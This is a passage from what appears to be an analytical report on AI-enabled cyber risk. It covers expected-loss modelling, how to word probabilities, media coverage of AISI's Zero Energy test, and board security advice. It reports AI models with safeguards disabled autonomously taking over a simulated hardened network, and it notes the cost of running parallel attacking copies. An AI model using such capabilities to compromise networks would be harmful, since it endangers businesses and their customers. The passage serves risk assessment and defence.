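The expected loss rises to about £5.7m. A single report has changed the estimates of both the number of attempts and the chance of success, because both depend on the same fact. Before the report, an analyst who ignored this link and multiplied the average number of attempts (39) by the average chance of success (2.6%) would have got an expected loss of about £3.0m, which is too low. SaferAI also calculates its scenarios as Bayesian networks, but Murray and colleagues say they don't measure one link of this kind, which is that more attackers would probably try if attacks succeeded more often.

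Jackson and colleagues use phishing to show how researchers could build a larger network. They start with the broad concern that AI will change attackers' methods faster than defenders can adapt. They then divide it into measurable facts, including how realistic the messages are, how well attackers choose their targets, how much of the work is automated and how many attacks take place. Evidence for these could come from benchmarks, experiments, crime statistics and expert opinion. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in messages from an automated AI system. The rate was the same for messages from human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing messages.

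Each figure needs interpretation before it goes into the network. Clicks don't always lead to theft, so the rise in the click rate from 12% to 54% doesn't mean that losses will rise by the same proportion. Jackson and colleagues also cite a count of 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. More than two of those five years passed before ChatGPT appeared, so someone still has to judge how much of the increase to attribute to AI, though the network makes that judgement visible.

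Engineers and ecologists already use Bayesian networks for rare events such as ship collisions and accidents that spread through a chemical plant. Jackson and colleagues argue that the networks work better with scarce data than Monte Carlo simulation or fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. The three methods can also be used together, as SaferAI does. When data are scarce, a Bayesian network's output depends mostly on the experts' initial probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that experts disagree about the threats, that companies may exaggerate them in industry reports to sell products, and that somebody must keep revising the network's structure as well as its probabilities.

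### When to act

Suppose a supplier offers the invented firm a security control that costs £1m a year and halves the chance that an attack succeeds. The control also halves the expected loss, so it pays for itself if the expected loss without it is more than £2m a year. In general, a control is worth buying when its annual cost is less than the expected annual loss without it multiplied by the fraction of that loss it prevents.

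Without AI, the control would save £0.6m a year and isn't worth buying. In the lowest AI case it would save £0.9m, which is still slightly too little, but it is worth buying in the other three. In the simulation, the expected loss is below £2m only about 0.6% of the time. If attempts and success rise and fall together, this increases to about 5%. The firm's small network supports the same advice, because the control is worth buying if there is even a 4% chance that the gangs have the better model.

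A more precise estimate of what AI can do would therefore probably not change the decision. The loss per successful attack matters more, and so far the firm has assumed that it is exactly £3m. If the loss is more than about £3.3m, the control pays for itself in every AI case. If it is less than about £0.8m, the control pays for itself in none. Criminals' takings, at least, can vary this much. According to figures collected by Murray and colleagues, attacks with LockBit, a well-known ransomware service, brought in an average ransom of about $53,000 each in the United States between 2020 and 2023. The average payout was about $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025, after police had disrupted the service. Ransoms are only part of a victim's loss, but a firm that took its figure from one bad year could be wrong by a factor of ten.

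The firm can narrow this range without learning anything about AI. It can practice restoring its systems from backups, work out what each day of lost business costs, and ask its insurer what similar companies have claimed. All of this should cost far less than the control.

A firm that already knew its loss per successful attack but doubted that AI had changed anything would need different evidence. If the chance of success is still 2%, the control pays for itself once attempts rise by two-thirds, from 20 a year to just over 33. The firm could count serious attempts for six months. At the old rate it would expect 10, and if attempts are independent, chance alone would produce 16 or more only about 5% of the time. It would learn very little from counting successful attacks, because at the old rate it would expect only one every two and a half years. It would learn more by hiring testers to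 attack its own network with an agent, without warning the staff who watch for intruders.

The claim that the control halves an attack's chance of success also needs checking, particularly if it comes from the supplier. At an expected loss of £4.05m, the control would still save more than it costs if it prevented only a quarter of successful attacks.

### Objections to putting numbers on the risk

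Critics say such estimates are falsely precise. An expected loss of £4.05m looks like a measurement, but it comes from two guessed ranges and an assumed loss. The firm should round the figure and publish the range. Its decision depends only on whether the expected loss exceeds £2m, which is much easier to judge than how large the loss is.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows how accurate the experts' estimates are. Weather forecasters learn from checking thousands of forecasts against what happened, but the experts in the SaferAI study have no such record for AI-assisted attacks. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed more with the group, as they should if disagreement made them less certain. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's estimate for a quantity with AI was only a third of the baseline,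 apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Averaging several experts' estimates reduces the effect of individual mistakes like this one, but it can't correct an error they all share.

Murray and colleagues propose to build a record by publishing predictions before the results of uplift studies are known. One of their scenarios already implies a prediction that others could check: once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt files. They expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. Even then, it would be hard to prove that AI caused it, because models and criminal methods are changing at the same time.

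Using a language model in place of experts adds another source of error. In the ransomware scenario, which human experts also estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. A difference of that size could reverse most spending decisions. The language model also sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI system, which makes no sense if that system can do everything the less capable one can. Murray and colleagues report that in earlier tests the language model's estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. For now, a language model is more useful for finding which quantities are worth an expert's time than for supplying the final figures.

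Expected losses also don't show how failures at different firms are connected. Imagine 100 firms, each with a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. On average, five will be breached each year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of 20 or more in a year is less than one in a million. But if all the firms depend on one supplier, and the 5% is the chance that an attacker compromises that supplier and through it every firm, then all 100 are breached together in about one year out of 20. The average is still five a year. Adding up separate estimates for each firm would not reveal this difference, which matters a great deal to an insurer or a government that would have to deal with all 100 breaches at once.

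A single firm's average loss can hide a rare, very large loss in the same way. Suppose that 95% of successful attacks on the invented firm cost £1m and the other 5% cost £41m. The average is still £3m and the expected annual loss without AI is still £1.2m, so under the rule the firm still shouldn't buy the control. But the firm has about a 2% chance each year of losing £41m, and in the highest AI case the chance is about 11%. If a loss of that size would bankrupt the firm, its owners may reasonably pay £1m a year to halve the chance, even though the control costs more than it saves on average. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably handles extreme losses badly, because experts find them hard to estimate. They suggest modelling such losses separately, and note that decision makers may prefer to know the probability of losing more than a given amount. A firm should ask for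 that probability as well as the average.

The best reply to all these objections is that decision makers rely on an estimate even when they don't state one. If the invented firm's board accepts that the control would halve its losses but rejects the control purely on cost, it has judged that the expected loss is below £2m, whether or not anyone has written that down. If the board writes the estimate down, a director can ask where the number of attempts came from, and next year's directors can compare the estimate with what happened. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction that AI will cause a "significant" increase in losses is very hard to disprove, unlike a prediction of a tenfold increase.

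This reply justifies stating an estimate but not trusting it. A written figure can do harm if people repeat it without its range, or if later reviewers adjust it slightly when they should start again. Murray and colleagues worry about the second problem in their own work, because their reviewers saw a finished baseline before giving their opinions.

### When a qualitative judgement serves better

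Some decisions don't need a risk calculation, because every plausible estimate leads to the same action. A company should change its default passwords whether its expected loss is £0.5m or £50m, because the change costs almost nothing. In such cases, it is better to spend the time taking the action than refining the estimate.

Multiplication also fails for attacks that have never happened. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium processing plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any factor for AI still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The plant's managers would do better to describe how such an attack might unfold and find the step at which they could most reliably stop it.

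A qualitative judgement may also be better when the main harm isn't financial. SaferAI converts all harm into dollars to make its scenarios comparable, but a hospital that does this has to put a price on patients' lives before it can compare a backup system with a new firewall. The hospital could instead set a limit, such as never being without patient records for more than four hours, and look for the cheapest way to meet it. Numbers would still help check whether a proposed system met the limit.

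## Wording the finding

Someone has to state the adviser's finding in a sentence, whether it is a number or a qualitative judgement. A press officer, a journalist and the person who prepares the board papers may each shorten that sentence before a decision maker reads it, so the adviser has to know which words can't be cut without changing its meaning.

### Five kinds of statement

A test can support several kinds of statement, and each needs different evidence.

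| Statement | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It happened once | Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts | A genuine success, confirmed from the record of the run |
| It happens at this rate | GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs | Repeated runs under the same conditions, with a margin of error |
| It can do at least this | Both Astra models can do at least what they did on Zero Energy | A genuine success, and reasons to think the set-up held the model back |
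| It does better than its predecessor | GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, and GPT-5.6 Sol 27% | Both models on the same tasks, with the same budget, tools and safeguards |
| It will probably do this by a date | Open-weight models will probably match Astra during 2027 | A trend, a reason to expect it to continue, and a definition of "match" |

Writers easily overstate a finding when they reword it. The EconoTimes headline *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) described twelve runs on one network as twelve tests, which a reader would picture as twelve different networks.

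Comparisons between models are unreliable when the models took different tests. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Zero Energy results show the Astra models to be "far more capable" than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may well be true, but the results can't establish it, because AISI has tested only OpenAI models on Zero Energy, and the ranges used to test Mythos Preview had an attack path built in. The CyScenarioBench comparison is sounder because Irregular gave both models the same exercises, which test whether a model can plan a whole attack, adapt and recover from setbacks.

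"At least" is clearer than "a conservative estimate", AISI's phrase, quoted in The Jakarta Post. An evaluator calls an estimate of capability conservative when it is probably too low. A security manager may think the phrase means the estimate is probably too high, because conservative planning in security means assuming the worst.

The forecast in the table comes from Peter Haigh of the NCSC. According to Help Net Security, he wrote that capabilities comparable to Astra's "will likely become available in open models during 2027". He gave an event, a date and a probability word, but he based the forecast on AISI's estimate of the lag between closed and open models, which AISI had called "not predictive" for the latest jumps. The forecast also can't be marked right or wrong, because "comparable" is undefined. A forecast that an open-weight model will solve Zero Energy at least once in ten runs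 by 31 December 2027 would be easy to check.

### AISI's model sentence

One sentence in AISI's post on the trend is a good model for stating a result in full. It gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon (16 minutes of a human expert's time) along with the set-up, the budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, the 80% success rate and the type of task. The sentence is clumsy, but each part prevents a particular mistake.

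| Part | What a reader may think without it |
|---|---|
| "We estimate" | AISI measured the figure directly, when in fact it fitted a curve and relied on experts' guesses for the length of most tasks |
| The set-up | No better scaffold could raise the figure |
| 2.5 million tokens | The model can't manage longer tasks at any price |
| 80% | The model always succeeds at tasks of this length |
| Human experts | The model itself works for 16 minutes |
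| Similar tasks | The figure applies to whole attacks on real companies |

The budget and the success rate affect the horizon most. In AISI's tests, a larger budget lengthened the horizon of the most advanced models about sevenfold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) gives an idea of the success rate's effect. In its software tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at a 50% success rate and about 15 minutes at 80%, so two honest reports on that model could differ by a factor of four.

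The sentence still lacks a margin of error and the exact version of the model. The version matters because AISI got its first completion of Cooling Tower from a newer version of Mythos Preview that kept the same name. AISI remarked that big jumps in capability don't always need a new release.

Retellings of the trend have dropped most of these parts. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* described the horizon for "reliable autonomous cyber operations" as doubling roughly every five months. It used "reliable" in place of 80%, left out the token budget, and called short, self-contained exercises "operations". The phrase also follows a remark about multi-stage attacks on networks, so a reader would assume that the trend came from AISI's ranges. AISI had only two ranges at the time and did not use them to estimate horizons.

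Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* went further, stating that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months". The length of tasks a model can handle can double, but "capabilities" have no unit, and a model that can handle 32-minute tasks instead of 16-minute ones is not twice as dangerous. If the figure comes from AISI's estimate of 4.7 months, it has also been changed. Over two years, doubling every 4.7 months multiplies task length by about 34, while doubling every 4 months multiplies it by 64.

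ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* kept the phrase "the length of cyber tasks" but reported the trend as the basis for the Prime Minister's warning about AI systems that could build themselves. Faster progress on hacking exercises is at most indirect evidence for that warning, and readers would be more likely to notice this if they knew what the tasks were.

### Likelihood and confidence

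Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how much an analyst trusts the evidence behind a judgement. The lower the confidence, the more the judgement might change when new evidence arrives.

Suppose a security team puts the chance of a serious break-in next year at 30%. If the estimate comes from ten years of records at 500 similar firms, one more report will hardly change it. If it comes from two consultants' guesses, one report could change it to 10% or 60%. The likelihood is 30% either way, but in the second case the directors might sensibly pay for better evidence before spending on defences.

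Analysts often fail to distinguish how likely a claim is from how good the evidence for it is. Google wrote in May 2026 that it had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped criminals find and exploit a flaw. Most readers probably took this to mean that AI involvement was very likely. It could also mean that Google had good evidence, which can support a judgement that something is only 50% likely.

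### The British and American scales

In 1951 American intelligence analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

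Official scales are meant to prevent this by giving each phrase a fixed range of probabilities. NCSC uses the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which sets standards for British government analysts. American agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reissued in 2015.

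| British yardstick | Range | ICD 203 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probably | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

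The scales mostly agree, but "unlikely" covers a much wider range on the American scale than on the British one. ICD 203 also requires analysts to explain the basis for their uncertainty, such as gaps in the information, and where appropriate to name developments that would change their judgement. It forbids them to put a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have moderate confidence that an attack is likely" breaks this rule, and a reader can't tell whether "moderate" weakens "likely".

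The yardstick changes the meaning of some well-known judgements. In May 2025 NCSC called fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027". On the yardstick that means a chance of 25% to 35%, though many people would take it as permission to stop worrying. A company that faced four independent threats, each with a 30% chance, would have a 76% chance of meeting at least one of them. In the next sentence of the assessment, NCSC wrote that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop". With no probability word, that sounds certain, but it can't be if full automation has a one in four chance.

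Officials may not always have the ranges in mind when they use the words. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the NCSC's annual review, says AI is "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors". Taken literally, that means about a 30% chance that AI will fundamentally change what Russia or a ransomware gang wants. The NCSC probably meant something closer to "remote chance".

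Haigh's best-known phrase after Zero Energy doesn't fit the yardstick. Help Net Security reports his view that it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise a share of British business networks unaided. He was free to choose his words because he was writing a blog post rather than a formal assessment. But "likely" means 55% to 75%, and a reader can't tell whether "perhaps" lowers that range or means that he had little confidence in it, which would call for a different response.

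Haigh's omission of the share of networks matters even more than the missing probability. If he meant at least one network in the country, "perhaps likely" is far too weak, since some companies still use default passwords. If he meant half of all networks, it may be too strong. The following version, with invented figures, is clearer and more useful to readers because it is specific enough to be proved wrong: "We judge it likely (55–75%) that the newest models, without safeguards, could take over at least one in ten of the business networks we see. Our confidence is low because, although we know those networks well, AISI has tested the models on only one simulated network."

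### What experiments show about readers

A scale helps only if readers apply it. The scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines "very likely" as a chance above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked volunteers to read sentences from the panel's reports and give the probability they thought the writers intended. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also look at the official scale, and others saw a numerical range beside each phrase.

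Readers consistently gave figures closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their figures also varied widely, partly with their political views and prior beliefs about climate change. Putting numbers inside the sentence brought the estimates closer to each other and to the intended meaning, for readers of every political outlook. Budescu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages in 2014 and found the same pattern. If readers of security warnings behave similarly, they will underestimate the probability of an attack described as "highly likely" and overestimate that of one described as a "remote chance".

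Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities: Very Likely to Be Somewhat More Confusing than Numbers*, tested the American intelligence scale by giving 924 people statements that used the phrases in ICD 203. With no guidance, readers' interpretations matched the scale 32% of the time on average. When the range appeared in brackets after the phrase, they matched 66% of the time. Letting readers click to open the full table, or hover over a phrase to see its range, did not substantially improve agreement.

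This is a problem for the NCSC's 2025 assessment, which puts the yardstick at the front and then uses its phrases without numbers. The result may not apply exactly, because a printed table is easier to consult than one behind a link. Still, putting "(25–35%)" after "unlikely" adds only a few characters and would probably help readers more than the table does.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that national security professionals were more cautious when they received probabilities as numbers rather than words. They were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This is some evidence against the worry that ministers and officials will treat a number as more certain than it is. However, when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence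 worse, especially among the least accurate. An agency should therefore check how accurate its analysts' past estimates were before it publishes their percentages.

Officials also fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Each participant read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

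These figures described the present, so they resemble a test score more than a forecast. AISI would probably lose almost no trust by writing that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs, which fits an underlying success rate of 74% to 100%. The experiments measured belief, though, not whether a director who trusts a warning will spend money in response.

### How the Zero Energy result travelled

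AISI worded its main claims carefully. Infosecurity Magazine quotes its conclusion that the models can "autonomously compromise a simulated, hardened enterprise network with no known attack path". Each adjective limits the claim, and "no known" is more accurate than "no" because the models did find a way through. According to cursdeguvernare.ro, AISI considered the findings evidence of substantial progress but asked for a nuanced reading. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI wrote that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold. "Support" is the right verb because a test on one range can't settle whether a model crosses a threshold about attacks in general.

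The loosest wording came from AISI's own chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote in a post on X, reproduced by Constantin, that the models "blew through" the tests. A headline then repeated the phrase. The NCSC used "a major step change" in its own headline. Journalists will quote the most vivid phrase available, so careful wording in a report will do little to prevent exaggerated coverage if officials are careless on social media.

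Several outlets chose the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, over the median of 15.4 hours. Engadget and Constantin put five hours in the headline and gave the median further down. The Jakarta Post wrote that the model "took just over five hours", and did not mention the median or that this was the fastest of twelve runs. Help Net Security reported only the median. Someone who read two of these accounts could reasonably think they described different tests.

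The fastest time depends on how many runs the evaluators make. If AISI had made 100 runs, it would probably have recorded one shorter than five hours, even with the same model. The median would have stayed about the same, so it better summarizes how the model usually performs.

The fastest run still matters, because an attacker could start twelve copies at once and stop when the first succeeded. At roughly $10 an hour per copy, that would cost about $650 and produce a result in around five hours, though twelve copies would also be easier to notice than one. A security team deciding how fast it must respond should therefore plan around the short time. The headlines would have been fair if they had added "as little as".

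In the Hindustan Times, Mathur made a different kind of error. He described Zero Energy as an attack on a "small, weakly defended company network, but with stronger security controls". AISI had used the first part of that description for The Last Ones, the older range, and then said that Zero Energy had stronger controls. Mathur seems to have combined the two descriptions. He correctly calls the network hardened later in the article, but a reader who stopped early would have learned only that AI can break into badly protected companies, which was already known in April. AISI made this mistake more likely by opening its post with the old result. A new finding should come before any comparison with older ones.

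Probability words are often the first thing lost when a finding is summarised. In November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely", or 80% to 90% on the yardstick, that by 2028 a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware. Its own press release was headlined "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", which drops the probability and widens the forecast from ransomware to all AI-powered attacks. The Straits Times headline, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, is defensible as advice, since anyone told of an 80% chance should expect the event. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* presents the attacks as certain in its headline but calls them "likely" in its first sentence, which is weaker than the NCSC's "highly likely".

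IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* handled the same judgement better. It kept "highly likely" and explained that this was a forecast, not evidence that such an attack had already happened. The clarification was useful because the article was about a real attack on a government department, which readers could easily have taken as proof that the forecast had come true.

### One result in four versions

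An overstated version of the Zero Energy result would be "AI can now hack into any secure company in five hours." "Any" generalizes from a single network. "Into" is wrong because the models already had a connection to internal systems, and five hours is the time of the fastest run. The sentence also omits that AISI had switched off the safeguards and that nobody was defending the network.

An understated version would read, "With its safety features removed, an AI model completed an artificial exercise that contained a configuration error and had no defenders." Every word is true, but an executive could quote it to justify postponing a security budget. It leaves out that the exercise had strong security controls, that no route had been planted, and that the model succeeded in all twelve attempts. The error only limits the result to what a model can do from inside a network, but the words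 "exercise" and "error" suggest that the result is void.

This wording would be correct but useless to a company director: "GPT-6.2 Astra achieved a 100% solve rate (n = 12) on Zero Energy at a median of 73.1 million tokens, cyber safeguards disabled." Another evaluator would want exactly this, but the director wouldn't know what Zero Energy is, whether 73.1 million tokens is a lot, or whether any of it concerns the company.

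A correct and usable version for that director might read:

> In a government test, an AI model took control of the most sensitive part of a simulated company network that had strong security controls. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, typically in about 15 hours, with nobody guiding it. It started with a connection to internal systems but no password. Its safeguards were off, and no security team was watching. The test does not show whether it could have got in from outside or avoided detection. Companies should not count on strong internal controls alone to stop an intruder like this.

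This version is much longer than the others, but a director can read it in half a minute. It leaves out the model's name, because the board isn't choosing between models, and describes the network instead of naming it. "Typically" shows that 15 hours is a middle value. The figure is there because it suggests how long a security team might have to react. A minister who wanted to know how many criminals could afford such an attack would need the median cost of $168 instead.

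The finding mentions only the consequence of the router fault, the connection to internal systems, because that is the part that affects the board. It leaves out the missing updates and the lack of internet access because neither would change what a director does. The last sentence warns against only one specific assumption, since a test without a security team can't show that hiring one would have worked.

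### How many caveats to include

AISI "spends a lot of the report on caveats", as Help Net Security remarked, and with good reason. Without the caveat about safeguards, readers might think that any subscriber could make the public version of the model do the same. Without the one about the security team, they might conclude that monitoring is pointless. A company that changed its plans because of a claim it later found to be exaggerated would also be slower to act on the next warning.

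But a reader who meets eight reasons to doubt a result may decide that it means nothing, even if none of the eight is serious. Caveats can also take the place of the finding. In the abstract of its technical report, AISI describes the purpose of the test and warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, but never mentions that two of the three models succeeded. And a director who doesn't want to spend money can pick from a long list one caveat that seems to excuse the company from acting.

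Caveats that would change the reader's decision belong beside the finding, and the others can go in an annex for specialists. It also helps to say which way each one biases the result. "The models had no internet access" and "there was no security team" look alike in a list, but the first probably made the attack harder and the second made it easier.

Caveats about missing evidence need particular care. Haigh wrote, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, that the results provide no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team". This is accurate, but a hurried reader will remember it as a finding that the models can't evade such a team, which nobody has shown. "The test had no security team, so it didn't measure whether a model could evade one" is harder to misread.

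Some caveats also expire. The caveat about safeguards is reassuring only until an open-weight model reaches the same level, which will probably happen during 2027, according to Haigh's forecast. A company that files the Zero Energy result under "safeguards off" in December 2026 should include a date for rechecking it.

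## Advising executives

After reading a test result, directors have to decide how much to spend, when work must finish, which weaknesses the company will tolerate, and how long it can manage without each of its systems. An adviser therefore has to explain what the result means for these decisions, and admit where it has no bearing on them.

### What a board can decide

The Zero Energy result is most useful for setting deadlines. Suppose a company's IT staff go home at 6 pm on Friday and return at 8 am on Monday, 62 hours later. An agent that got inside as they left and worked at the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would control the network by about 9:30 on Saturday morning. At GPT-6 Astra's pace, it would do so early on Sunday afternoon. A real network might take more or less time, but staff who work office hours may come back too late. The board can then decide whether to pay for weekend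 cover.

| What the board sets | Question it has to answer | What Zero Energy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Money | How much loss would the spending prevent? | Little, because AISI measured the attacker's costs and not a victim's |
| Deadlines | How fast must staff respond, and when must slow projects finish? | An intruder may need less than a weekend |
| Tolerated exposure | Which known weaknesses may remain, and until when? | Strong internal controls may not contain an intruder |
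| Acceptable downtime | How long can the company work without each system? | Nothing, because the models did no damage |

Companies often accept security risks without deciding to. A firm that keeps postponing the replacement of an unsupported server has accepted the risk of running it, but probably has no record of who accepted that risk or for how long. An adviser can help simply by putting the server on the agenda with a date beside it.

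### How official advice developed in 2026

On 15 April, about a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two British ministers wrote to the country's business leaders. In *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) asked them to discuss cyber risk at the next board meeting and regularly afterwards, and to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections. The ministers also asked businesses to follow the NCSC's advice and join Early Warning, its free service for telling organisations about possible attacks on them.

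The ministers cited AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. They also wrote that capabilities were doubling every four months. Readers of the letter couldn't check this figure because AISI didn't publish its own estimate until May.

These findings were a reason to act sooner, but the basis for the three steps was that most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups. Kendall and Jarvis added that organisations with the certificate are "significantly less likely" to suffer a damaging incident, but gave no figure. Careful companies are more likely to apply for the certificate, so it may not account for the whole difference.

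Eight days later, New Zealand's NCSC gave senior leaders eleven questions to put to their security staff. It cited Anthropic's own report on Mythos Preview and no independent test. With overlapping questions combined, they ask:

- whether the organisation has a programme for managing vulnerabilities, how well it works and whether it needs to change
- how the programme would cope with more frequent patching
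- whether there is a policy for outsiders who want to report a flaw
- how staff find and fix flaws in software the organisation wrote itself
- how suppliers show that their systems are secure
- how staff would detect and contain suspicious activity
- what plans exist for an incident, and what the last rehearsal showed
- how the organisation protects its critical systems
- how more resources would improve security

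Security staff can answer most of these questions with a reassuring description that a director can't judge. The question about the last rehearsal is better because the answer is a result. A director can reword the others the same way, for example by asking how many hours the last urgent update took to reach every internet-facing system. The list also leaves out how long the organisation could work without each critical system. Security staff can't settle that for the board, because it depends on customers, contracts and cash.

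In June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It lists five actions: reduce unnecessary access and connections, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten control over who can log in, and prepare for incidents. The agencies said these actions are "not new, but are now urgent". They also told leaders that having controls is not enough and that boards must be confident the controls will work during a real incident.

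The statement names no model and cites no test. The agencies may have had secret intelligence to support it, but a director could rely only on the agencies' authority.

Peter Haigh's December post for the NCSC was the first of these documents to appear after the Zero Energy result, and its advice was more specific. Help Net Security reports that Haigh advised organisations to patch within hours, review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, and replace or take offline any internet-facing systems they couldn't scan, patch or monitor. Until they had dealt with those systems, they were to assume that intruders might already be inside.

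A company can keep some of its 2025 analysis, such as the list of systems that hold customer records, which is probably still right. It needs to review any part that assumes attackers are short of skill or time, such as a judgement that a flaw can safely be left unfixed because only an expert could exploit it. The end of 2025 is only a rough cut-off, because an analysis from March 2026 also predates the first completion of The Last Ones and may contain the same assumption.

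### Would the advice differ if the models had failed?

An adviser can check whether a recommendation is based on a test result by asking whether the recommendation would change if the result were the opposite.

Much of the support for Haigh's list comes from ordinary incidents. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 began with attackers exploiting public-facing applications or remote services, sending phishing messages or misusing valid accounts.

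| Recommendation in December | Main evidence for it | If both Astra models had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce internet exposure | Two of the four common routes go through internet-facing systems | Same advice |
| Fix flaws within hours | Attackers already use AI to write exploits for newly patched software | Same advice |
| Monitor and be ready to isolate systems | Intruders need time inside, whether human or AI | Same advice, with less idea of how much time |
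| Take systems offline if nobody can maintain them | Attackers exploit old flaws that owners can't fix | Same advice |
| Protect administrators' accounts | Valid accounts are a common way in, and an administrator's password hash was the goal on Zero Energy | Same advice, slightly weaker evidence |
| Review analyses from 2025 or earlier | The models did what AISI had expected no 2026 model to do | Weaker advice, resting on the results since April |

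The earlier documents support these answers. In April, Infosecurity Magazine quoted AISI as saying it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Ministers and agencies still recommended much the same measures in April and June as Haigh did in December.

Haigh thinks the measures are old and only the urgency is new. This view is reasonable, because a test can change when a company should act without changing what it should do. It also helps the board, because measures that make sense whether or not the models succeed will still make sense if the next test contradicts this one.

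But the urgency needs separate evidence, and recent attacks provide more than Zero Energy does. ITPro reports that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK adds that the attackers used old weaknesses, and that their tools' only advantages over an ordinary attacker were speed, persistence and low cost. Even if better detection explains part of the increase, a company with old weaknesses had good reason to hurry before AISI published anything about Zero Energy.

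A board also needs a date before it can act on an urgent warning. Clarke reports in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in April that organisations should update their defences with "10 times urgency". A board can't put that in a plan, but it can bring a server replacement forward from September to March and decide which other project will have to wait.

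The same check is useful against sales pitches. If a supplier says that Zero Energy shows the need for its AI monitoring product, the board can ask what the test would have shown if the models had failed. AISI did not test any such product, so neither success nor failure by the models could be evidence that the product works.

### Whether firms can patch within hours

A software update can break other programs that depend on the software it changes. Companies therefore like to test an update on spare machines for a few days before installing it everywhere. A rule that requires installation within hours removes most of that testing time, and a hospital or factory could shut down its own services by installing an update that breaks other software.

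Haigh's deadline appears to apply only to internet-connected systems, since it comes directly after his points about them in Infosecurity Magazine's list. He also wrote of "addressing" vulnerabilities, so a company can sometimes meet the deadline by disconnecting a system or switching off the faulty feature until it has tested the update.

The NCSC had already accepted in May that some organisations can't update everything at once. According to Computer Weekly, it advised them to start with systems that face the internet and then, if they have capacity to spare, update critical security systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* adds that organisations should switch on automatic updates and otherwise rank flaws by risk. One system for ranking flaws, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, has staff answer questions such as whether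 attackers are already using the flaw and how much damage they could do with it.

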